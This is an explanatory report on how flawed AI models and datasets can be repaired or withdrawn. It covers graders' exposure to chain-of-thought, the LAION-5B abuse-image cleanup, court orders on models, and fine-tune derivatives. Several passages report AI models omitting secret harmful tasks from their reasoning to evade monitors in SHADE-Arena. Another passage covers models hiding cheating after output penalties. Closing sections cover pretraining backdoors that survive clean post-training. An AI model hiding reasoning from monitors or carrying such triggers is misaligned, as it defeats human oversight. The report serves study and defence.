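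Readers' trust in OpenAI's conclusion should also depend on how they treat the evidence it didn't share. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking example unlikely but could not share their reasons. The company may well have had models search the episodes for anything so alarming. Redwood's reviewer found the analysis very reasonable if readers assume that the missing facts favour OpenAI, somewhat weaker if they use only what OpenAI shared, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that OpenAI selected facts to persuade them. Using only what OpenAI shared is the fairest way to decide a repair status, because it credits the company for the rerun and the experiments but not for an explanation that nobody outside the company can examine.

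### Other influences on the reasoning

Some of the same critics think these errors mattered less than other things the companies do in training. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to the errors.

One possible influence is the practice of starting a model's training with reasoning written by earlier models. Anthropic started training Opus 4.6 on transcripts that came largely from Opus 4.5. Its April update traces the practice back further, to early models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Each generation could have learned a little of that restraint from the one before.

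Penalising a model's final output can also change its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of toy experiments with this result. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated, its reasoning omitted the cheating too, even though they had not penalised the reasoning. Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that the cheating was easy enough to need little or no reasoning, and that the model could have learned habits specific to a single task. If this happens in large models, it could affect far more than 1.5% of episodes, because developers routinely grade outputs.

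These causes are hard to separate in Opus 4.6. In SHADE-Arena, a test that Anthropic uses, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. In the February system card, Anthropic suggested that such omissions might come from the use of earlier models' reasoning and from a tendency to do some thinking in the answer itself. But if Opus 4.6 learned mainly from Opus 4.5, inheritance alone doesn't explain why it mentioned the task so much less often. The accidental exposure of 0.2% of episodes might have contributed, as might any other difference between the two models.

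In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed the secret task undetected in about 3.8% of SHADE-Arena transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for previous models. By August, according to thezvi's summary, the company had come to believe that the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful to how the model reached its answers. The argument that accidents matter little is therefore weaker for Mythos Preview than for the OpenAI models.

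Anthropic's overall case for safety is weakened less than this one source of evidence. Even in April, Anthropic did not consider monitoring a reliable way to tell whether a model was attempting something harmful, since studies had found many cases in which models left important information out of their reasoning. It relied on the weaker claim that if a topic is missing from the reasoning, the model is probably not thinking about it in a long series of steps. To test this for mathematics, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and found that the model solved problems just as well, so it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording. This test can detect information hidden in the wording, but not thoughts that the model left out of the text.

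### A status for each model

Nothing can change the fact that these models were exposed during training. It is still unclear whether the exposure made their reasoning less useful to a monitor. The table shows the position as of August 2026, using the statuses from the first section.

| Model | Episodes exposed | Evidence of an effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Instant | Some; Redwood gives no share | Rerun found no change in monitorability score | Not affected, as far as the score can measure |
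| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Score fairly constant, but no rerun | Unknown; a large effect is unlikely |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1%, first reported as about 8% | Anthropic believes there was substantial damage, according to thezvi | Unrepaired |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2%, first reported as under 0.01% | Fewer mentions of secret tasks, cause unclear | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Some; Anthropic's April update gives no separate share | None specific to this error | Unknown |
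| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 1.4% and 0.27% | None specific to this error | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | None specific to this error | Unknown |

For rare omissions, such as a goal that a model has learned never to mention, every row would be "unknown", including GPT-5.4 Instant's. The statuses also depend on defining the flaw by its cause. Someone running a monitor may care only whether the reasoning leaves things out, whatever the cause, and by that definition Opus 4.6 is unrepaired.

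None of these models is "corrected", which would require a new version trained without the exposure and tested for what the old one may have learned to omit. OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest, but OpenAI ran it for comparison, and Redwood does not describe it as a replacement for the released model. OpenAI's detection system and Anthropic's new controls can protect only models trained after the companies introduced them. Even those models may learn from the older ones' reasoning, so a scan that finds no problem in their own reward code would not be enough to call them "not affected".

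## What withdrawals and court orders reach

Anthropic and OpenAI can still change or retire the models whose reasoning their graders saw, because they host those models themselves. LAION, a German non-profit, had no such control over LAION-5B, a dataset that anyone could download and use to train image models. LAION distributed only a list of 5.8 billion web links to images, each paired with a caption, and developers downloaded the images themselves.

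In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. He compared hashes, short codes computed from a file, with those of known abuse images. He used both cryptographic hashes, which change completely if anyone alters the file at all, and perceptual hashes, which stay much the same when somebody resizes or re-saves a picture. He then looked for similar pictures and ran classifiers over the data. The researchers did not view the images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the matches to child-protection organisations, which confirmed them where possible. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) puts the total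 at more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of them externally validated.

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day ahead, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner, but it already knew that its filters might have missed something. 404 Media found that LAION's lead engineer had told a researcher on Discord that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". After the takedown, LAION posted a notice urging everyone with a copy to delete or clean it, but could not make them do so.

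### Removing links without pointing to them

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION could search for abuse images without opening any links because it had computed a hash of every image in March 2023, to guard against anyone replacing the picture behind an old link. In 2024 it compared those hashes with 16.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with 3,114 from Thiel.

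The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British list 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to 2,861, but LAION removed only 2,236 links, presumably because some links matched more than one list. The removed links include all 1,008 that Stanford had validated.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says this refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. Many of the links were probably dead by 2024, so fewer could still be opened. But the lists contain only images that someone had already found and reported, so the total including uncatalogued abuse images could be higher. Cryptographic hashes also miss a known image that someone has re-saved. About 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, and LAION does not explain why.

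A second filter catches some images that the hashes miss. A classifier had estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely each image was to be unsafe. For the main research version of Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed about 65 million pairs that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious words in their text. But Thiel had found 92 images that scored below 0.95, so a similar image that hadn't been catalogued could pass both filters. A stricter version, with a threshold of 0.45, leaves out 176 million pairs, including most sexual images of adults.

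Re-LAION-5B therefore counts as corrected for the images the partner organisations knew of in July 2024. If they later add an image to their lists, someone will have to run the comparison again.

People who still had the old dataset needed to know which entries to delete, but a published list of 2,236 links would have been a directory of abuse images. LAION instead let them compare their copy with the new one and delete everything that appears only in the old. For the research version, this removes tens of millions of pairs, most of them harmless. Only about one in 29,000 is a link that LAION matched to a suspected abuse image. Anyone holding a smaller dataset derived from LAION-5B can do the same without downloading all of Re-LAION-5B.

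The diff matters most to people who downloaded the images as well as the list. If a website deletes an abuse image, its link goes dead, but a copy that a researcher saved in 2022 stays on the researcher's disk. LAION's estimate that more than half of the matched links were dead therefore doesn't apply to images people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had such material unless they had taken extraordinary measures. Nobody knows how many people with old copies ran the comparison, so the status of those copies is unknown.

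### The models trained on the images

Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Stanford's advice focused on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator whose weights anyone could download, rather than on every model trained on LAION-5B. A Forbes article in the AI Incident Database reports that Stanford wanted people to stop using models built on version 1.5 unless those models had proper safeguards. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering such models for download, particularly ones that people often used to generate abusive images.

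An image generator can have two flaws that are easy to confuse: its developers trained it on images of real child abuse, and it can generate new abuse images. No later change to the weights can undo the first, and *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024) argues that even harmless use of such a model victimises the children again. Stanford researchers quoted by 404 Media thought that the illegal images probably had some influence on the model's ability to generate new ones, but not necessarily a drastic one, since a model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children. In a Partnership on AI case study (2024), the child-safety organisation Thorn likewise names both the abuse images and the mixture of explicit pictures of adults with ordinary pictures of minors.

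A model retrained without the 2,236 links would therefore avoid the first flaw, as far as anyone could tell, but might still have the second. Leaving out most of the adult sexual images, as the stricter Re-LAION-5B does, would probably do more to fix it.

Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the Stanford report. Runway, which had released it, removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION published the cleaned dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Writers for IEEE Spectrum had been asking Hugging Face about the model, and one of them had recently contacted Runway, so they suspected their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down. Stability AI, which had paid for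 the computing power to train the model, said it had neither released nor maintained that version.

This history makes it hard to say whether anyone withdrew the model because of the flaw. Runway gave a different explanation, and a user who read only its statement would have no reason to delete their copy.

There were a great many copies. In the month before the removal, Hugging Face had counted over 6 million downloads of the model. This isn't a count of people, since a program can fetch the same files every time it starts, but it was the most downloaded image generator on the site. Several facts about what happened next are on record:

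- Civitai, a site for sharing image models, still offered version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. It told the writers in IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.
- Other users put the model back on Hugging Face. One labelled Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page an archival re-upload, and another, on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, called theirs a mirror of the Runway original.
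- DeepInfra, a company that runs models for its customers, stopped running version 1.5 because few people used it. Its page for DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* tells customers that it now redirects their requests to a newer model.

Thorn reported in November 2024 that models based on version 1.5, further trained on adult sexual images, were still the most popular means of generating abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to such images. Runway had removed the official copy less than three months earlier, too recently for the report to show the long-term effect, but the people who most concerned Stanford were still using the model. The removal may have had more effect on ordinary users, who tend to take whatever the standard page offers, but there are no comparable figures for them.

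### A model withdrawn within hours

People had eight months to copy Stable Diffusion, but WizardLM-2, a language model that Microsoft researchers released in April 2024, spread almost immediately. The researchers published it on GitHub and Hugging Face and deleted it a few hours later. In a statement that Android Authority reproduces, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which was required before release. Microsoft's rules called for approval by its Deployment Safety Board, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

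Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded it again. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet. OctoAI also kept running the model for customers after the withdrawal under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone searching for WizardLM-2 might not have recognised it.

When Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, it had not checked the model for a flaw, so the model's status was unknown. OctoAI then worked with Vijil, a testing company, which gave the model 9,900 prompts meant to draw out toxic answers. WizardLM-2 had an average pass rate of 98.33% across nine categories, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model it was fine-tuned from. WizardLM-2 did worst on adversarial attacks, where it failed two of only 50 prompts.

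OctoAI was selling access to the model, so it had an interest in a good result, and a test for toxic language wouldn't detect most other flaws. Even so, OctoAI published its results, while Microsoft had released the model without any such results. If Microsoft had found a serious flaw a week later, the model's users would have depended on OctoAI and others like it to pass on the warning, because Microsoft's own page for the model was gone.

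When a maker withdraws weights by deleting their page, users lose the place where they would look for a warning or a corrected version. The maker could instead remove only the files and leave the page up with the reason for the withdrawal, the date, and the hashes of the affected files, so that anyone with a copy could identify it.

### What three legal remedies cover

A court or regulator can order a company to delete an artifact, while LAION could only request it, but the court or regulator still has to choose which artifact. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made that choice in its case against Everalbum, a photo app maker. A group of authors made a different choice when they settled Bartz v. Anthropic, a case over pirated books. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a third approach in its Opinion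 28/2024 on AI models.

| | Training data | The maker's models | Copies held by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum order (2021) | Delete photos of departed users and face data made without consent | Delete all models developed with app users' biometric data | No express duty to recover them |
| Bartz settlement (2026) | Destroy the pirated files and copies made from them | No duty to delete | No duty to recover them |
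| EU opinion (2024) | Regulators may order erasure | Regulators may order erasure if it is proportionate | A company that runs someone else's model must make its own check |

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos. According to the FTC, the company switched on face recognition without asking most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete those photos. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings, the numbers it had computed from faces without consent, and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from app users. Lawyers at the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) wrote that this was apparently the FTC's first settlement to require deleting models or algorithms, although the agency's 2019 order against Cambridge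 Analytica had also covered algorithms derived from wrongly obtained data.

The definition depends on a model's origin, so the FTC did not have to show that any user's face had left a trace in the weights or changed the model's behavior. It therefore avoided the kind of dispute that Redwood Research had with OpenAI over small effects. It is somewhat unclear whether the definition covers a model trained on an affected model's outputs, since such a model might never have used the photos directly.

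Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It later renamed itself Paravision, and in a 2022 compliance report it said that it had submitted the statements and that the face-recognition technology it was selling to businesses and governments had not been trained on anything from the app. The FTC could demand records and interview staff, but the public evidence that the models are gone comes only from the company.

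Anthropic's settlement with book authors requires it to destroy files, not models. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In 2025 a judge held that training a model on books was fair use, which left the downloading as the main claim. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. According to the Authors Guild, it must also destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, except material it is legally required to preserve. Courthouse News gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment.

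One author asked the court to have Anthropic's models deleted too. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 20 July 2026) rejected this and similar requests because they went beyond what the settlement could provide. It also noted Anthropic's statement that neither collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is correct, deleting those models would not have removed anything learned from the pirated files. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic trained for research and never sold.

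The authors gave up only claims about what Anthropic had done with their books before 25 August 2025. They kept any claims about what its models write, so an author who finds a chapter of their book in a model's output can still sue. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms are appealing their exclusion from the lawyers' fees, which would not extend the remedy to models.

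### The European opinion's three scenarios

Under the European opinion, the test is whether the model still contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data is insignificant, whether someone attacks the weights or just asks the model questions. The test takes account of all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

Suppose Larch, the invented developer from the first section, had trained its reasoning model on patients' messages without a legal basis. The opinion's three scenarios would apply as follows:

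1. Larch keeps running the model, which still contains personal data. Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes this later use unlawful as well.
2. The hospital-software firm runs the model, which still contains personal data. The firm has to make an appropriate check on whether Larch built it unlawfully. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk.
3. Larch makes the model anonymous before anyone puts it to use. If running it then involves no personal data, EU data protection law doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach doesn't make that operation unlawful. Larch can still face penalties for the training.

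The second scenario is unusual because it gives a duty to someone who had no part in the breach. Neither the Everalbum order nor the Bartz settlement puts such a duty on a customer. But the hospital firm could carry out this duty only if it knew where the model came from, and most models on Hugging Face list no training data.

Under the third scenario, a model can become acceptable even if its training was not. The FTC's order against Everalbum had no such exception, so the company had to delete any model developed with the photos, even if nobody could recover a face from it. But the European approach requires evidence about what the weights contain, which is much harder to produce than a list of training files. Unlearning is the problem of removing particular data from a trained model and proving that it has been removed.

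Regulators can order a company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. Under the opinion, they should weigh the circumstances, so erasing the model is possible but not the normal result.

### Whether weights contain copies

Under copyright law, what a court order can reach may depend on whether a model's weights contain a copy of the protected work. If they contain a copy of a song, everyone who copies the weights also copies the song, and an order against infringing copies could apply to the weights themselves. If they don't, the song's owner has to rely on claims about the training or the outputs.

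Two courts gave apparently opposite rulings within a week in November 2025. The English High Court decided Getty Images v. Stability AI on 4 November. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that it had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the model, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the model's weights were not one because they did not store any of Getty's pictures.

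On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled in GEMA v. OpenAI that the weights of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models store only patterns learned from the whole of the training data, not particular texts. The court found it irrelevant that the lyrics were stored as numbers that assign probabilities to words, since anyone could make them readable again with a prompt. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works in order to analyse them, did not cover lasting copies in a model.

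The Munich court took the same view of music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose models generate songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original but still counts as a copy. The court found infringement at four points: training in the United States, memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* adds that Suno may not produce close imitations of the six songs in the case without permission.

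The Munich ruling conflicts with the English one, but less directly than The Freelance suggests. Getty argued that making the model would have been an infringement if Stability AI had done it in Britain, not that the weights contained reproductions of its photographs. GEMA had outputs that matched specific songs. An English court would have had different evidence to consider if a model had recited a whole lyric. The Munich court's reasoning depends on being able to extract the work from the model, so a model might contain one famous song but nothing recognisable of many obscure ones.

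All three rulings came from courts of first instance, and the English judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the question of infringing copies. Until higher courts settle the matter, a file that a developer distributes in both cities may count as a copy of a song in Munich but not in London.

A company ordered to keep six songs out of its outputs could add a filter that blocks them, but this would mitigate the flaw rather than repair it. If the unlawful copy is in the weights, the company would have to change the model or stop supplying it in Germany.

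### Whether to order models destroyed

The main argument for destroying the model is that a company shouldn't profit from data it had no right to use. Once a model has learned from the photos, the company has already gained most of their commercial value, so it would lose little by deleting only the photos. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, argued in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He noted that the commission had earlier let companies keep algorithms built from ill-gotten data.

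Destruction is also simple to define, because a regulator needs to know which data went into which model but doesn't have to measure what the model learned. When the data is as harmful as abuse images, one can also argue that nobody should keep using a model trained on it, however little the data influenced the model. Thiel seems to have had this in mind when he told ABC News that the next step after LAION's clean-up was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images.

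However, a rule that requires deleting any model developed "in part" with bad data ignores how small that part was. LAION removed only about one in every 2.6 million links. If the Everalbum rule had been applied to every model trained on LAION-5B, it would also have required deleting models used for medical or scientific research, whose users had done nothing wrong and might have had no replacement. The European opinion handles this better by requiring proportionality, but this makes results harder to predict.

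By 2022 Paravision was selling highly ranked face-recognition technology that it said owed nothing to the app. The order evidently did not ruin the company, which weakens the objection that destroying models is too severe. But losing an old model is not much of a punishment for a company that already has a replacement. The same order would be much more severe for a company whose only model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

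Destroying a model can also destroy evidence. Researchers could no longer test what the model had learned, and people harmed by it might be unable to prove their case. The Everalbum order let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, including evidence for pending lawsuits, if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why.

The main problem with ordering a company to destroy weights it has released is that other people already have copies. If a court had ordered Runway to destroy Stable Diffusion 1.5 in December 2023, Runway could have complied within an hour, but Civitai would still have had its copy. Orders to destroy models work best against a company that holds the only copy, as Everalbum may have done. When thousands of people have downloaded a model, a regulator would achieve more by requiring the few large sites that most people download from to take down known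 copies. Those sites could recognise exact copies by their hash, but fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model changes its hash.

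## Fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies

A site that blocks copies of a flawed model by matching their hashes will miss the model's derivatives, which may still have the flaw. Whether anyone can remove the flaw from a derivative depends on how its makers produced it and what they kept.

### How people make a derivative

A model's weights sit in matrices, which are tables of numbers. Let *W* be one of these matrices in the original model and *D* the matching matrix in a derivative. People commonly get from *W* to *D* in four ways:

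- Full fine-tuning continues the training and can change every number: *D* = *W* + Δ, where Δ is the learned change.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes its add-on by multiplying two thin matrices: *D* = *W* + *BA*.
- Merging takes a weighted sum of several models' matrices: *D* = λ₁*W*₁ + λ₂*W*₂ + …, where the shares λ usually add up to 1.
- Quantization, the usual form of compression, rounds each weight to a multiple of some step *s*: *D* = *s* × round(*W*/*s*).

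Anyone who has both files can recover Δ by subtracting *W* from *D*. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) calls this difference a task vector and notes that people can add, subtract or merge such vectors to change a model's behaviour.

LoRA saves space because *B* and *A* are small. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *ReLoRA*). A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix contains 16 million numbers, but at rank 16 its *B* and *A* together contain only 128,000. The pair is called an adapter. *Heirloom* (2026) describes one with 17.4 million numbers, about 1% as many as the model it modifies.

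Quantization removes detail from a model's weights without adding anything new. With a step of 0.1, the file stores the weight 0.437 as the whole number 4, and the program uses it as 0.4. No weight within the format's range changes by more than half a step.

All four formulas still contain *W*, and derivatives usually behave much like their parents. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared the next word that derived models and many possible parents each produced for the same random prompts. The true parent agreed with the derivative more often than any other candidate in 93% of cases in one collection of models and 89% in another.

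### Correcting the base

Suppose Larch corrects its reasoning model by training it further on the right dose conversions, and publishes the new weights, *W*\*. The hospital firm's file still contains *W* + Δ, because the firm used *W* only as the starting point for its training, and Larch's later versions don't update the file. The hobbyist's compressed copy is a rounded version of *W* + Δ, so it doesn't change either.

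LoRA is a partial exception because an adapter file contains only *B* and *A*, which a program adds to whichever base it loads. If the program always fetches the newest file under the base model's name, its users will switch to *W*\* + *BA* as soon as Larch publishes *W*\*, possibly before anyone has tested that combination.

The firm could also make the combination on purpose, by adding its old change to the corrected base. *PortLLM* (2024) states the assumption behind this, which is that *W*\* + Δ\* ≈ *W*\* + Δ, where Δ\* is the change the firm would have learned by training on the new base. The firm doesn't have to work out Δ, because Larch can publish the difference between its two versions as a patch. The firm can then add the patch to its own weights to get the same result: (*W* + Δ) + (*W*\* − *W*) = *W*\* + Δ.

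To see when this works, imagine a model with two weights. One converts milligrams to micrograms and should be 1,000, but Larch's flawed training set it to 1. The other converts hours to minutes. Larch never trained the model to do this, so the weight is 0 until the firm's fine-tuning raises it to 60.

| Case | Base | Learned change | Sum | 5 mg becomes | 2 hours become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
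| The firm's fine-tune today | (1, 0) | (0, 60) | (1, 60) | 5 µg | 120 minutes |
| Corrected base, same change | (1000, 0) | (0, 60) | (1000, 60) | 5,000 µg | 120 minutes |
| Corrected base, but the change had partly fixed doses | (1000, 0) | (500, 60) | (1500, 60) | 7,500 µg | 120 minutes |
| Base retrained from scratch, same change | (0, 1000) | (0, 60) | (0, 1060) | 5,300 µg | 0 minutes |

The second row shows the repair the firm hopes for. In the third row, the firm's training data included a few correct conversions, so its fine-tuning had already moved the dose weight from 1 to 501. Adding the same 500 to a base that is already correct makes every dose 50% too large, even though each correction was sensible on its own.

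In the last row, Larch has retrained the model from scratch, and the two jobs have swapped positions. The new base converts doses perfectly, because its later layers look for the dose in the second position, but the firm's 60 now lands on the dose weight. Something like this happens in real networks. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* that the units in a layer can swap places without affecting the output if the next layer's weights swap to match. Two models trained from different random starts are therefore unlikely to have their units in the same order.

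The repair can also fail because the flaw is in Δ. If the firm used Larch's old model to write some of its training examples, fine-tuning on them may have taught its model the wrong doses again, possibly even if those examples never mention a dose, as in subliminal learning. Adding Δ to a clean base would then bring the flaw back.

### Experiments with moving a change

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of Meta's raw Llama 3.0 from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to the raw Llama 3.1, with no further training. The resulting model scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with 36.4% for the raw Llama 3.1 and 80.5% for Meta's own instruction-following version.

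On a set of competition mathematics problems, however, it scored 29.9%, while Meta's own version scored 50.3%. The old instruction-following model had scored 28.8%, so the transferred change seems to have carried over that model's limits. A flaw picked up during fine-tuning could presumably transfer the same way.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on three languages, much as an outside firm might, and applied the changes from each fine-tune to Llama 3.1. The Turkish model still scored 43.2% on a general knowledge test after the transfer, compared with 27.7% for the unmodified Llama 3.1. The transfer didn't help with Sinhala because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

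In a more controlled experiment, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. They then added the change learned at each earlier checkpoint to the last one:

| What they added to the last checkpoint | Score on school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5% |
| Change learned 6,000 steps earlier | 77.1% |
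| Change learned at the end of the first stage of pre-training | 70.3% |
| Change learned at step 600,000 of the first stage | 17.3% |
| Change learned at step 300,000 of the first stage | 19.6% |

The change from the nearest checkpoint worked slightly better than fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly, while changes from the two earliest checkpoints ruined the model. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between two versions when any weighted average of them also performs well. Fine-tuning the model that had scored 19.6% raised its score to 78.6%, but this required the training data.

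Transferring a fine-tuning change is much harder between models that were pre-trained separately. Rinaldi and colleagues used two image models with the same architecture that had learned from different datasets. Adding one model's fine-tuning change to the other lowered accuracy on all four image tasks, by 0.15 to 22 percentage points. They then matched the corresponding units in the two models and reordered the change to fit. This turned the losses into gains, but the largest was only 5 points, from 49% to 54% on satellite images. Ordinary fine-tuning had scored well above 95% on the same task.

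If the new base has a different architecture, it may be impossible to add the old adapter to it. The new base in *Heirloom* has fewer layers than the old one and a different vocabulary, so the old adapter does not fit. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) notes that people usually have to retrain or discard their adapters when a base is replaced, and offers a method for converting them. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) offers another, which recovered a substantial part of the benefit in image models but fell short of ordinary fine-tuning.

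Retraining every derivative takes a lot of computing time. Xu and colleagues estimate that a provider with 2,000 adapters, each needing four hours on one graphics processor, would use 8,000 processor-hours for every update of the base. Their method starts from a rescaled mixture of the old adapter and the base's update, then trains further. On one language task it reached the target accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours from scratch. It still needs the task's training data, and Rinaldi and colleagues point out that privacy or storage rules may have forced the owner to delete it. A hospital firm that trained on patients' letters, for example, could easily have had to delete them.

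The base's maker and its users therefore have conflicting interests. For Larch, retraining from scratch without the bad batch is the most thorough repair, but the new model will probably differ so much from the old one that the firm can't reuse its change. A short round of corrective training is less thorough but keeps the new model close to the old one. The many models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 would face the harder case, because only a base retrained without the abuse images would avoid their original flaw.

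All these experiments measured whether the derivative kept its skill after the move, but none checked whether a known flaw in the base was gone. The firm would have to test both whether the model still writes good discharge letters and whether it gives the right doses, because it could pass one test and fail the other.

### Patches for a whole family

Some researchers have designed patches to work on many derivatives. In *TRACE* (2026), the provider trains one patch for each base model and adds it to the weights of any fine-tune built on that base, without seeing the user's data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) extracts a patch from the original model and attaches it to public fine-tunes of that model. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a short learned prefix that customers can apply themselves, because infrequent major releases leave users for long periods on models with known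 safety gaps.

These patches are meant to make models safer, for example by restoring refusals of harmful requests. They might not work for a wrong dose conversion, which is a different kind of flaw. The repair status also depends on the form of the patch. The adapter and the prefix are separate from the model's weights, so a derivative that uses one is mitigated only until somebody removes it. A patch added permanently to the weights creates a new version, which could count as corrected if tests showed that the flaw was gone.

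With any of these, the derivative's owner still has to learn that the patch exists and install it.

### Whether more training removes a flaw

The firm might hope that its own fine-tuning had already removed Larch's error. The best evidence on whether fine-tuning removes flaws comes from experiments in which researchers plant one deliberately, so that they know what to look for. The planted flaw is usually a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

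*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights, trained from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, although 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, so a developer can't dismiss a bad batch just because it is a tiny share of the data. But the poisoned documents all taught the same thing, and accidental errors are usually less consistent.

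The team also tested whether training on clean data would remove a backdoor. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The behaviour weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the bad documents into the earlier data. In one version it faded faster at first than in another, but after 3,000 steps it was the stronger of the two. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

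Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this. They planted a harmful command in the pre-training of models that were to operate a computer, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. Their measure counts a test prompt if the model produces the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. These are the results for their largest model, which has 4 billion weights, with two different triggers:

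| After | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Training on preferences | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training had almost no effect on the first trigger and may have slightly weakened the second. Larger models kept more of the behaviour. With the first trigger, the final rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion.

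The rates had been low before post-training because the base models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The backdoor appeared once fine-tuning taught them that format. A base model can therefore pass a test that its fine-tuned version would fail. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor either. After pre-training, the 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% with the planted data and 58.3% without it.

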